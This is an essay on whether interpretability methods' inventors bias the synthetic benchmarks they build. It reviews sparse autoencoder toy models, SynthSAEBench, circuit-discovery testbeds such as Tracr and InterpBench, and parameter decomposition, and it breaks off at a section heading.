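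Gustafsson and Hörnquist tried to be strict when testing their yeast predictions during development. They used cross-validation, which means hiding part of the known data and predicting it from the rest, and got a rank correlation of 0.857. On the organizers' hidden answers, the same method reached 0.624. Part of the drop occurred because the scientist who supplied the data had picked some of the 50 genes for their surprising behavior. The rest probably comes from choosing among many versions of the method by their cross-validation scores.

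The DNA methylation methods also had less flattering results in neutral tests. These results aren't necessarily more accurate, since a neutral team can run a good method badly.

A direct test would have each team compare its own method with the same rival on simulated data, but let only a randomly chosen half of the teams see the correct answers. Hiding the answers might lower the share of teams that declare their own method the winner from 95% to 64%, the two rates in the methylation study. An 80% chance of detecting a drop that large would require about 24 teams in each half, and a drop half as large would require about 70 in each. Even the smaller of these tests would need more teams than the 29 that the DREAM network challenge attracted in total.

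## Sparse autoencoders and the synthetic data built to test them

Researchers who want to test SAEs against a known answer usually generate the test data by the rule that SAEs themselves assume, adding up a few directions from a large stock:

x = b + c₁g₁ + c₂g₂ + … + c_N g_N

Each g is a feature the builder planted, each c is that feature's strength, and nearly all the strengths are zero in any one example. The SAE receives only x, and it succeeds if its learned directions match the planted features. Lee Sharkey ran an early test of this kind in 2022, according to *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025). *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) calls this setup the standard synthetic setting in SAE research.

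They defend the shared assumption as a minimum requirement, since an SAE that fails even on such data is unlikely to work on a real language model. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, cite research suggesting that some concepts in real models, such as the days of the week, need several dimensions instead of a single direction. Data generated by the equation above contain no such concepts, so even a perfect score on them doesn't show how well an SAE would handle them.

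The assumption can't favor one SAE over another, because they all share it. But the equation doesn't specify other properties of the data, such as how often each feature appears, how much the features overlap and whether some appear only together with others. Each new type of SAE is based on its inventors' beliefs about these properties, and they tend to build the same beliefs into their test data.

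### Matryoshka SAEs and a tree of twenty features

Suppose a model has one feature for punctuation marks and another for commas. Their directions are at right angles and have length 1, and each feature has strength 1 when present. The comma feature is a child of the punctuation feature, since every comma is a punctuation mark. On a comma, both features are present, so the activity is parent + child.

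A classic SAE has a penalty equal to the total of its strengths (the L1 penalty). If it codes the two features separately, the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. If it uses one merged direction, (parent + child)/√2, the strength is √2 and the penalty is about 1.41. Both versions reproduce the activity exactly, so merging gives a lower loss whenever the penalty's weight is above zero. No direction for the child alone is necessary, because every comma is also punctuation. The SAE ends up with one direction for commas and another for all punctuation except commas.

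Researchers call this feature absorption. Anyone who used the second direction to detect punctuation would miss every comma. The blog post *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* makes the related argument that the penalty may lead SAEs to learn common combinations of features instead of the features themselves.

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, proposed a remedy that they named after Russian nesting dolls. A Matryoshka SAE puts its directions in a fixed order. The first m₁ directions must reproduce the activity as well as they can on their own, then the first m₂, and so on up to the full set. Training minimizes the sum of the errors at all levels:

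loss = Σₘ ‖x − (approximation using only the first m directions)‖² + penalties

Suppose the first level contains only the punctuation direction. If this direction fires on a comma, the level misses only the child feature, and its squared error is 1. If it doesn't fire, the level misses both features and the error is 2. Absorption therefore adds 1 to this level's error, which outweighs the reduction in the L1 penalty unless that penalty is heavily weighted.

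Bussmann and colleagues first tested Matryoshka SAEs on a toy model "designed to exhibit feature absorption". It has 20 features in a 20-dimensional space, arranged in a tree so that a child appears only with its parent. They trained an ordinary SAE and a Matryoshka SAE with 20 directions each. The ordinary SAE's directions for parent features stopped activating whenever a child appeared, while the Matryoshka SAE's stayed active. The directions the Matryoshka SAE learned matched the toy model's features almost perfectly.

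The comparison strongly favored the new method. It had only one competitor, which was almost certain to fail given the arithmetic above. Both SAEs had exactly as many directions as there were features, a number nobody knows for a real model. The appendix also lists, among the components specific to the Matryoshka version, a control that steered it toward the true average of 1.23 active features. This control probably didn't decide the result, since absorption lowers the loss at any positive penalty. The toy model is better understood as an illustration of how the remedy works than as a fair comparison.

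Bussmann and colleagues partly avoided the self-assessment trap by taking the design of their toy model from a 2024 paper by David Chanin and others, who had described absorption but had no stake in the Matryoshka SAE. They also used a procedure from that paper to test for absorption in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. With 40 directions active on average, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for BatchTopK, a popular type of SAE that Bussmann had also helped to invent. But the Matryoshka SAE reproduced slightly less of the variance in the model's activity, 70% instead of 72%. The toy model's result therefore held in a real model, at least for the one defect the toy model was designed to show.

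### Feature hedging

A toy model built around one defect can't reveal others. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found that an SAE with too few directions mixes correlated features together. The inner levels of a Matryoshka SAE are at risk of this because they have very few directions.

In their simplest example, an SAE has a single direction for two features. The parent appears in 25% of examples, and the child in a fifth of those. Ideally the direction would match the parent and ignore the child. Instead, it contained a component of the child about a quarter as large as that of the parent. A short calculation gives almost the same number. A direction tilted by an angle θ from the parent toward the child captures, on average, a squared length of

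0.20 cos²θ + 0.05 (cos θ + sin θ)²

This is largest at θ ≈ 13°, where the child's component is 0.24 times the parent's. The tilt reduces the average squared error from 0.050 to 0.038, so training will favor it. Chanin and colleagues call this feature hedging and conclude that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging.

Chanin and colleagues then proposed their own version, the balance Matryoshka SAE, which gives the inner levels less weight. In a toy model with one parent and three children, an inner weight of 0.25 made the two errors roughly cancel, and the SAE recovered the features almost perfectly. On Gemma-2-2B, slightly reducing the weight improved most, but not all, of the scores they tried. They also showed that no single weight can always balance the two errors.

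Costa and colleagues, who were also testing a method of their own, found a different weakness in the Matryoshka SAE. Their Matching Pursuit SAE picks the direction that best matches the activity, subtracts that part and repeats this on the remainder. They tested it on an adapted version of the Matryoshka toy model with 11 parent features, three of which had three children each. Features on the same level could overlap, but features on different levels were at right angles. The Matryoshka SAE kept parents and children apart but distorted the relations between siblings, and only the Matching Pursuit SAE recovered both.

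The subtraction step requires levels to be at right angles, so that removing a parent leaves its child intact. If their cosine is 0.15, removing the parent leaves the child minus 0.15 times the parent, and such errors accumulate when many features are active. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that the method may suit other kinds of structure poorly, and they write that their goal was not a "superior" SAE.

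*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that Matryoshka training doesn't guarantee the same useful features from one run to the next, and proposes another method to fix this. The critics' interest in promoting their own methods doesn't make their criticisms wrong, but each group showed its method's advantage on a toy model that contained the problem the method solves.

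### SynthSAEBench

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider such toy models too small, too unrealistic and too different from one another for comparing types of SAE. Their alternative, from February 2026, represents 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. To generate an example, the program draws correlated random numbers, one for each feature, and turns on the features whose numbers exceed a threshold. About two thirds of the features belong to 128 trees, where a child is turned off if its parent is off, and only one of several siblings can be on. On average, 34 features are on in each example. The researchers give the SAEs only 4,096 directions because, they argue, real models also have more features than any SAE has directions.

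They trained five types of SAE:

- the classic type with the L1 penalty
- JumpReLU, in which each direction has its own learned threshold
- BatchTopK, which keeps the strongest directions across a whole batch of examples, so that the number per example can vary
- Matryoshka, in a version based on BatchTopK
- Matching Pursuit

One score pairs each learned direction with a different planted feature and averages the cosines of the pairs. Another, the F1 score, treats each direction as a detector for its closest feature and combines its misses and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1. Matryoshka SAEs were best on both scores, with F1 peaking at about 0.88, although they reproduced the activity poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs reproduced the activity best but recovered features poorly. Simple detectors trained with the correct answers reached an average F1 of 0.97, so the data contained enough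 information to outperform all the SAEs.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. With fewer dimensions, the same features have to overlap more. The greater overlap made every type of SAE except Matching Pursuit worse at reproducing the activity. Matching Pursuit got better at reproducing it but recovered the features less well. They conclude that Matching Pursuit exploits accidental overlaps.

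A rough calculation supports them. Out of 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, the one closest to a given activity typically has a cosine of about 0.14 with it. Subtracting the activity's component along that direction removes 0.14², or about 2%, of the remaining variance, even if the direction is unrelated to the features present. In 256 dimensions the cosine is about 0.24, and each step removes nearly 6%. A method that takes 25 such steps can greatly reduce its error without finding any features.

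Matching Pursuit beat the other methods on its inventors' toy model but did badly at the same task on SynthSAEBench, which other people built. SynthSAEBench is more realistic than the toy model in how its features overlap, since features must overlap when they far outnumber the dimensions.

Some of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's choices helped particular SAEs. They gave the Matryoshka SAE a training term they had devised, which revives unused directions and clearly improved its results, most of all when few directions were active. They also adjusted JumpReLU's settings to suit the synthetic data. Matryoshka still led when they changed the correlations, frequencies and tree depth, but when the features' strengths varied a lot, the classic SAE matched the planted directions best.

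They argue that the benchmark is realistic because it reproduces patterns seen in real language models, including good feature scores for Matryoshka and poor ones for Matching Pursuit. Toy models of 20 features offer no comparable evidence. But Chanin had published the Matching Pursuit result in 2025, before the benchmark came out. If known results like this one influenced the benchmark's settings, the agreement is weaker evidence of realism than a successful prediction would have been.

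They also conclude that the bottleneck is in the SAEs, "not in the representation hypothesis", the idea that features are directions. The claim about SAEs follows from their results, but the claim about the hypothesis doesn't. The hypothesis is true by construction in their synthetic data, so testing on that data can't show whether it holds in real models. SAEs could be failing in real models both because of their own limitations and because the hypothesis is wrong.

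### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports a much worse result from another synthetic test that same month. The test data contained 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, which appeared independently of one another, with an average of 20 active at a time. The SAEs' settings matched the data, with 3,200 directions and a target of 20 active ones.

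When all features were equally frequent, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs reproduced about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features, counting those matched with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK, an older type that keeps the 20 strongest directions for every example, recovered 99.9% of the features. When the frequencies varied widely, all four types reproduced about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good reconstruction doesn't show that an SAE has found the true features.

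| | SynthSAEBench | Korznikov and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| Planted features | 16,384 | 3,200 |
| Dimensions | 768 | 100 |
| Cosine between a feature and its closest neighbor | About 0.15 | About 0.37 |
| Features active at once | 34 | 20 |
| Directions in each SAE | 4,096 | 3,200 |
| Trees and correlations | Yes | No |
| Best at recovering features | Matryoshka (TopK not tested) | TopK (Matching Pursuit not tested) |

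The 0.37 is an estimate for random directions, and the other figures come from the two papers.

The most quoted result is that SAEs explain 71% of the variance but recover only 7–9% of the features. The size of that gap is largely due to the feature frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues chose. The most common features appear in 6% of examples and the rarest in about 3 per million. The most frequent 9% of features account for about 59% of all appearances, and the rarest half for less than 1%. An SAE could miss the rarest half and still explain almost as much of the variance. Real features may well have such uneven frequencies, so the result is still a useful warning.

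The result with equal frequencies is more striking, because an SAE can't do well there by finding only the common features. The small number of dimensions matters here, because it makes active features hard to tell from inactive ones even for an SAE that already knows all the true directions. Suppose such an SAE measures each feature's strength by projecting the activity onto that feature's direction, and every active feature has strength 1. The other features add noise with a standard deviation of about √(20/100) = 0.45, so about 40 of the roughly 3,180 inactive features would read above 1, twice as many as are really active. With the numbers from SynthSAEBench, the noise is √(34/768) = 0.21, and the expected number of inactive features reading above 1 is about 0.02.

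Korznikov and colleagues chose 32 features per dimension because that ratio is common in real SAEs. But the overlap between features depends much more on the number of dimensions than on this ratio. Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions, and with 32 times as many random directions, the cosine between a direction and its nearest neighbor would typically be only 0.09. A realistic number of dimensions would therefore make the task considerably easier in that respect, although Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic setting "would only increase the difficulty" because theirs leaves out correlations.

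TopK solved the task almost completely, so the failure of the other three reflects those SAEs, as Korznikov and colleagues trained them, and not just the data. The researchers suggest that TopK's strict limit for every example leaves training less room to find alternative solutions.

Elsewhere in the paper, they describe TopK's success as "an artifact of that simplified setup", because on a real model a trained TopK autoencoder did little better than versions with partly random components. This undermines their argument, because if success on these data doesn't carry over to real models, the three failures may not either.

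### The same data with opposite rankings

Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four types of SAE on SynthSAEBench, scoring each by the average cosine between features and their closest matches.

| | Score with 20 active directions | Score with 100 active directions |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| JumpReLU | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| BatchTopK | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Matryoshka | 0.31 | 0.38 |

Matryoshka came last, although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had ranked it above both JumpReLU and BatchTopK on the same benchmark. The data can't be the cause of this reversal. Korznikov and colleagues used the training settings from their own experiment, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used the settings they recommend, including their new training term for Matryoshka. The two groups also scored the results differently, since only Chanin and Garriga-Alonso required each direction to match a different feature.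 Nobody has yet separated the effects of the settings from those of the scoring.

When Nießl and colleagues swapped study designs between biology papers, the methods' ranks depended mostly on whose data they used. Here the ranks changed even though the data stayed the same. Evidently, a shared benchmark doesn't settle a comparison if each group trains the competing methods itself.

### Who had a method to defend

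The author lists show that all five groups of builders had also proposed an SAE.

| Synthetic test | SAE proposed by its builders | Best at recovering features |
|---|---|---|
| Bussmann and colleagues, 20 features | Matryoshka | Matryoshka |
| Chanin and colleagues, 4 features | Balance Matryoshka | Balance Matryoshka |
| Costa and colleagues, 20 features | Matching Pursuit | Matching Pursuit |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 16,384 features | Balance Matryoshka (not tested) | Matryoshka |
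| Korznikov and colleagues, 3,200 features | OrtSAE (not tested) | TopK |

The builders' own method won on all three small toy models. This resembles the record in computational biology, but three hand-picked cases can't show how often it happens. They also can't measure any advantage a method has on its builders' own toy model, because the groups didn't run each other's methods on each other's toy models with a common score.

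The two larger tests are harder to judge. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had proposed a variant of the Matryoshka SAE, and their benchmark ranks the original Matryoshka SAE first. But they had also published one of the main criticisms of the original, so they don't seem simply biased toward it. *OrtSAE*, by Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), proposed an SAE that pushes its directions toward right angles, and the same six people later wrote the paper on sanity checks. They left OrtSAE out of their test, so it couldn't come first. But finding that the established types fail makes a new type more attractive and supports the evaluation procedure they recommend in the same paper.

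It would be hard to find benchmark builders without such ties. Neel Nanda, for example, co-wrote the papers that introduced JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. Any bias in a synthetic test can also affect more than its ranking of SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) later used SynthSAEBench as the ground truth for judging other SAE metrics.

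## Circuit discovery and transformers with a known algorithm

To test a circuit-finding method, researchers need a whole network with a known circuit, not just artificial activity. Language models are transformers, networks with two main kinds of parts. Attention heads move information from one position in the text to another, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process the information at each position separately. Each part can use the output of every earlier part, which gives GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, about 32,000 connections.

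### Compiling a program into a transformer

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduces a compiler that translates a short program into a transformer's weights, the stored numbers that determine what it computes. The algorithm is therefore known before the network is built. One program in the paper computes, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are x. For the input x, a, c, x, the correct output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

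Tracr compiles a program in six steps:

1. It draws a graph of the program's operations.
2. It lists the values that each operation can produce.
3. It turns each operation into a part of a transformer. Operations on a single position become MLPs, and operations that combine positions become attention heads.
4. It assigns the parts to layers, so that each comes after the parts it depends on.
5. It reserves separate dimensions of the model's internal activity for each variable.
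6. It writes out the weights.

In the example, an MLP marks every x with a 1 and every other letter with a 0, and an attention head then averages the marks up to each position. The circuit consists of these two parts and their connections.

### How ACDC removes connections

In the same year, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced ACDC, which automates an experiment that researchers had been doing by hand. For example, GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. To find the circuit for this, ACDC also needs a corrupted prompt, a similar sentence that gives the model no reason to prefer those numbers. It stores the model's activity on the corrupted prompt, then works backward from the output. At each connection, it replaces the normal signal with the stored one and measures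 how far the output moves away from that of the intact model. The measure is the KL divergence between the two sets of output probabilities, p for the intact model and q for the altered one:

D = Σ p × log(p/q)

If the replacement raises D by less than a threshold τ, ACDC removes the connection permanently; otherwise it keeps it. A higher threshold therefore leaves a smaller circuit. On the task with the years, one run kept 68 connections, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

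Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with two older methods, which they had to adapt because neither was designed to find circuits. Subnetwork Probing (SP) learns through training which parts a model can do without, and HISP ranks the parts by estimated importance. The tests included two Tracr models and three circuits that people had found in language models. The score was the AUC, which is high if a method finds the true connections before it adds false ones.

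| Tracr model | Replacement signal | ACDC | SP | HISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of x | From another input | 0.679 | 0.525 | 0.679 |
| Reverse a list | From another input | 0.200 | 0.193 | 0.577 |
| Fraction of x | Zeros | 1.000 | 0.829 | 0.679 |
| Reverse a list | Zeros | 1.000 | 0.801 | 0.577 |

ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced signals with zeros, but it did badly when it replaced them with signals from another input, which was the method Conmy and colleagues preferred. Their main text nevertheless calls ACDC "overall" the "optimal algorithm" and lists the reversal task among those where it beat both rivals. But in their own table, ACDC scored 0.200 on that task and HISP scored 0.577.

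On the three language-model tasks, ACDC came first when all methods used the KL divergence, but it fell behind both rivals on two of the three when they used each task's own measure of success. Conmy and colleagues published these numbers and wrote that ACDC is not robust, so a careful reader could see how much the results depended on the settings.

### Training a network around a known circuit

Tracr models are a poor stand-in for real ones because most of their weights and activity are zero. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore trained new networks to carry out the compiled programs. Their method, strict interchange intervention training, makes chosen parts of the new network do the work of particular parts of the compiled model. With the program that computes the fraction of x's, it works like this:

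1. Assign each part of the compiled model to a part in the same layer of the new network. The new network has more attention heads, so some get no role.
2. Take two inputs, such as x, a, c, x and a, x, a, a. Run the compiled model on the first input, but swap in the marks it computed for the second. Its output becomes 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, the correct answer for the second input. Make the same swap in the assigned MLP of the new network, and adjust the weights to bring its output closer to this answer.
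3. Swap the activity of a part that has no role, and adjust the weights to keep the output at the correct answer for the first input.
4. Run the new network without any swap, and adjust the weights toward the correct answer.
5. Repeat with other inputs and parts until the network passes all the checks on inputs that were not used for training.

An older version of the method left out the third step, and parts without a role performed some of the computation. Even the strict version lets these parts add a constant to the output, because swapping in activity from another input doesn't change a constant. Replacing their activity with zeros removes the constant. In one network, zeroing a typical part outside the circuit changed 75% of the outputs. Gupta and colleagues concede that their circuits may not be "entirely true", though they point out that researchers widely regard zeroing as unreliable.

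### The 2024 ranking

InterpBench contains 86 networks, and Gupta and colleagues used 16 of them to compare ACDC with four rivals. Two were versions of SP, one that selects parts and one that selects connections. Another was edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed, Rager and Conmy had introduced in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023). ACDC has to run the model again for every connection it tests. EAP saves this time by estimating all the effects at once:

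estimated effect = |(corrupted signal − normal signal) · gradient|

The gradient measures how much the task score changes when the signal changes slightly. The last competing method, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the normal and corrupted states, which makes the estimate more accurate when the score doesn't change linearly with the signal.

| Rival | Chance that ACDC scores higher | p-value |
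|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.91 | 0.00006 |
| SP on parts | 0.74 | 0.0004 |
| EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| SP on connections | 0.54 | 0.03 |

The middle column compares ACDC's score on a randomly chosen network with the rival's score on another, so 0.5 would be a tie. ACDC's near tie with SP on connections is reported as statistically significant, but the test Gupta and colleagues name would give a p-value of about 0.7, because it ignores which scores belong to the same network. The published values probably come from comparing the methods network by network. If so, ACDC's lead was small but fairly consistent.

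EAP may have done poorly because of how Gupta and colleagues trained the networks. They found very small gradients, possibly because they had trained the networks until the outputs contained no errors. Syed and colleagues had already warned that EAP doesn't work when the gradient is zero. The small gradients also weaken the argument that InterpBench is a worst-case test, and that a method that fails on it will therefore fail on large models too. EAP could fail on InterpBench because of these gradients and still work on an ordinary language model.

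The training method also resembles ACDC. It trains the network so that swaps outside the circuit don't change its output, and ACDC removes the connections where a swap makes little difference. The competing methods use much the same criterion, but EAP only estimates the effect that ACDC measures directly. ACDC might have scored lower on a testbed that defined a circuit differently.

### The people behind the methods and the testbeds

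Tracr and ACDC have no authors in common. ACDC and InterpBench share one, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who also co-wrote SynthSAEBench. Garriga-Alonso proposed the InterpBench project, advised on it and did the final editing, while Gupta and Arcuschin set up the circuit-finding methods and ran the experiments and statistical tests. Arthur Conmy, ACDC's first author, also co-wrote EAP.

Garriga-Alonso therefore had a stake in ACDC's result, but the overlap doesn't show that this stake affected the ranking. Gupta and colleagues included EAP-IG and described it as equal to ACDC on their benchmark. They could have left EAP-IG out to give ACDC a clear win, as Pawel and colleagues left out the elastic net to make AINET look better. Conmy even stated in a paper's title that a newer method outperforms ACDC, though the paper still fits the usual pattern because the newer method was also Conmy's.

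### Later tests by other people

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) reran ACDC and its four rivals on 15 InterpBench networks and one network the team had trained itself. The paper shares no authors with ACDC, EAP or InterpBench. Tan, Maynard and colleagues were promoting two methods of their own, but had no obvious reason to care how the other five ranked against each other.

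| Method | Median AUC | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.581 |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 0.615 |
| EAP | 0.960 | 0.487 |
| SP on connections | 0.855 | 0.509 |
| SP on parts | 0.848 | 0.352 |

Average precision depends more than AUC on whether a method's top choices are correct. ACDC and EAP-IG stayed ahead on both scores, which supports this part of the 2024 ranking. EAP did much better than before and came third by AUC, but the reason is unclear because the set of networks was at least partly different. The order of the top two depends on the scoring. When Tan and colleagues calculated the AUC from only ten circuit sizes, following the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, EAP-IG had the highest median.

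The rerun makes it less likely that Gupta and colleagues favored ACDC by running its rivals badly. It can't show whether their networks suit ACDC, because Tan and colleagues used nearly the same ones. Checking that requires results from other people's testbeds. On the Tracr models, ACDC's scores range from 0.200 to 1.000 depending on the replacement signal.

Tan and colleagues' own methods didn't win. Both ranked below ACDC, EAP-IG and EAP on the AUC in the table, and they came second and third in the comparison at the ten circuit sizes. CircuitLasso, the new method in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026), didn't win either. On InterpBench it made about 2.3 errors per network, counting missed and false connections, compared with 2.2 for EAP-IG and 3.0 for EAP, though the paper emphasizes that CircuitLasso added the fewest false connections. These are only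 two papers, but new methods almost always win in the surveys of computational biology, and here the inventors were using a testbed that other people had built.

Tan and colleagues also found flaws in the testbed. They excluded one network as defective and another 48 because their circuits duplicated those of eight networks they kept. Many of the programs handle each item separately, for example by squaring it or adding 1, and such programs can easily have the same circuit. Several of the 16 programs in the 2024 ranking also work this way, so the ranking probably covers fewer than 16 distinct circuits.

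### When the usual score prefers the wrong circuit

Without ground truth, researchers usually judge a circuit by its faithfulness, which is how closely it reproduces the model's output when they replace all the signals outside it. ACDC uses the same measure to decide which connections to remove. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared faithfulness with a simpler measure, the share of new prompts on which the circuit gives the same answer as the whole model. They took pairs of equally large circuits that ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and SP had found on four language-model tasks. Depending on the method, the circuit with fewer matching answers had the better faithfulness score in 13% to 24% of the pairs.

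On ten InterpBench networks, Geng and colleagues also compared the known circuit with altered versions of the same size. When they took the replacement signals from other prompts, a worse version rarely scored higher on faithfulness, and the average loss was never more than 0.34 percentage points of matching answers. When they used zeros instead, a worse version scored higher in 72% of comparisons in one network, with an average loss of 61 points. But zeros also remove the constant contributions that InterpBench's training allows outside the circuit, so the testbed may be partly responsible for this failure.

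A circuit can also reproduce a model's answers without containing the right connections. In Tan and colleagues' rerun, SP on connections preserved the networks' behavior almost as well as ACDC (0.952 versus 0.956) but was much worse at finding the true circuit. Researchers can detect this only on a testbed where the true circuit is known. However, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that some researchers doubt that results on synthetic benchmarks carry over to naturally trained transformers. InterpBench's networks are tiny, and each performs a single task.

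### Do the inventors have to build the testbed?

One defense of the overlap is that only people who understand circuit-finding methods can build a usable testbed. Training networks like those in InterpBench is difficult. Gupta and colleagues had to adjust the weight of the strictness step for each task, using values from 0.4 to 10. When Tan and colleagues applied the same procedure to 30 further programs, they got only eight usable networks. One program didn't compile in time, and the networks for the other 21 didn't reproduce their programs' behavior. Gupta and colleagues had already obtained 59 networks from the same collection, so the programs that remained may have been harder.

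This is a good argument for involving experts, but they don't have to be the inventors of a competing method. Lindner and colleagues built Tracr without having worked on ACDC. Tan and colleagues used the published procedure to make eight new networks, and they noticed the duplicates in the original collection. Inventors can also explain how to run their methods without choosing the networks or the score, much as the experts did in Thiébaut and colleagues' blinded study.

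The eight new networks come from the same training procedure, so they are less independent than they look. If that procedure causes the tiny gradients, EAP will be at the same disadvantage on these networks. A more independent test of ACDC would need another way of building a known circuit into a network.

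## Parameter decomposition and the toy models its authors built

Tracr and InterpBench start from a known program and put it into a network. Researchers developing parameter decomposition, a newer family of interpretability methods, mostly trained small networks on simple tasks instead. They then inferred which mechanisms the networks must have learned and used these as the ground truth. If the inference is wrong, a method can match the ground truth perfectly and still describe the network incorrectly.

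### Splitting up the weights

Parameter decomposition divides up a model's weights, rather than its activations as SAEs do. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) imagine a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The fact may be spread over many neurons in several layers, but they expect a single component of the weights to hold it. Removing that component should change the output only on inputs for which the network needs the fact.

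Their method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), writes the full list of weights θ as a sum of components of the same length:

θ ≈ P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

Training adjusts the components to reduce three losses:

- **Faithfulness** is the average squared difference between θ and the sum of the components.
- **Minimality** makes a few components do the work. For each input, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output. It keeps only the top-ranked ones and measures how far the output moves from the original.
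- **Simplicity** is a penalty Σ|λ|^p, with p between 0 and 1, on the singular values λ of the active components' weight matrices. It favors matrices with few nonzero singular values, which perform simpler operations.

Without the simplicity loss, one component containing all the weights would score perfectly.

Braun and colleagues tested APD on three toy models and reported that it found the ground truth in each, up to a small error.

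| Toy model | What the network does | Expected mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Superposition | Squeezes 5 features into 2 dimensions, or 40 into 10, and restores them | One per feature |
| Compressed computation | Computes 100 functions with 50 neurons | One per function |
| Cross-layer representations | Does the same task with 25 neurons in each of two layers | One per function, spanning both layers |

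Braun and colleagues built the last two toy models and took the first from earlier work by other researchers. The first model's ground truth is easy to justify, because its weight matrix has one column per feature and the network needs a column only when that feature is present. APD's components pointed in almost exactly the right directions, with average cosines above 0.99, but had only about 90% of the right length. The smallest version of this model was so brittle that APD needed a special adjustment, which Braun and colleagues disclosed.

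### Stochastic Parameter Decomposition

APD had two practical problems. Every component was as large as the whole network, and the user had to guess in advance how many components an input needs. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed both with a new method, SPD. It splits each weight matrix W into simple pieces, each of which reads from one direction v and writes to one direction u:

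W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ

For every input, small extra networks predict each piece's importance g, from 0 (removable) to 1 (necessary). SPD then multiplies the piece by

m = g + (1 − g)r, with r drawn at random between 0 and 1

A necessary piece keeps its full strength, while a removable one can end up with any strength from none to full. The total loss is

faithfulness + β₁ × (output error) + β₂ × (output error, altering one layer at a time) + β₃ × Σ g^p

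The last term pushes every importance toward zero. The output errors push back if weakening a piece changes what the network does.

On the superposition model, SPD's pieces had an average cosine similarity of 1.000 with the true columns, and their lengths were within about 1% of the correct values. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey also added harder toy models on which APD performed poorly or failed.

### A hundred functions and fifty neurons

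The compressed-computation model takes 100 inputs, most of them zero at any time and the rest between −1 and 1. For each input x, it should output x + ReLU(x), where ReLU(x) equals x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The network maps each input to a random direction in a 1,000-dimensional space. A residual connection carries the result directly to the output, and 50 neurons add to it. The residual connection supplies x, so the neurons apparently have to compute 100 ReLU functions.

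A network could use one neuron for each of 50 functions and ignore the other 50, which would give a squared error of 1/12, or about 0.083, per active input. The trained network's error was about 0.06, and it handled all 100 inputs similarly, so it seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons. Real networks may do this too, which made the model an attractive test.

Braun and colleagues called what their network did "compressed computation" because they suspected that it was subtly different from "computation in superposition". Theorists already used that term for networks that share neurons among many functions, relying on only a few being needed at once. The team left the question for later. They also explained that they chose 1,000 dimensions because the network beat the simple baseline there.

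Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the direct path. A hundred random directions in 1,000 dimensions are not exactly at right angles. They typically overlap by about 1/√1000, or 0.03, so the direct path delivers each input with small amounts of the others mixed in. To match the labels, the neurons have to produce

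ReLU(x) + Mx

where the mixing matrix M corrects for the overlaps. Nobody had meant to include the second term.

To test the role of M, they trained a simpler network without the direct path, put M into the labels explicitly and varied the size of M. The network's advantage grew with M, up to a point, and vanished when they removed M. They also checked whether the mixing only helped training find a solution that would work without it. When they trained a network with mixing and then continued training without it, the error immediately rose to the baseline or above.

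The extra mixing term makes the task easier because it makes some directions matter less than others. Suppose, as a simplification, that the network multiplies positive inputs by a matrix and outputs nothing for negative ones. With 50 neurons, this matrix can handle only 50 of the 100 independent directions. Without mixing, all directions matter equally, so the network loses half of what it needs. With mixing, their weights (the eigenvalues of I + M, where I is the identity matrix) range from about 0.3 to 1.5, so the network can cover the 50 largest and lose only the smaller ones. The error is then roughly 0.065, including the mixing terms the network gets wrong for negative inputs. The trained network's error was close to this. Bhagat and colleagues also found that the neurons' directions were concentrated in the 50 dimensions that M weights most heavily.

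Stefan Heimersheim, one of APD's three core contributors, was the senior author of this follow-up. The other three authors had not worked on APD. So one of the testbed's builders helped show that it didn't contain what it seemed to, which somewhat weakened his earlier paper.

### Matching a ground truth that isn't there

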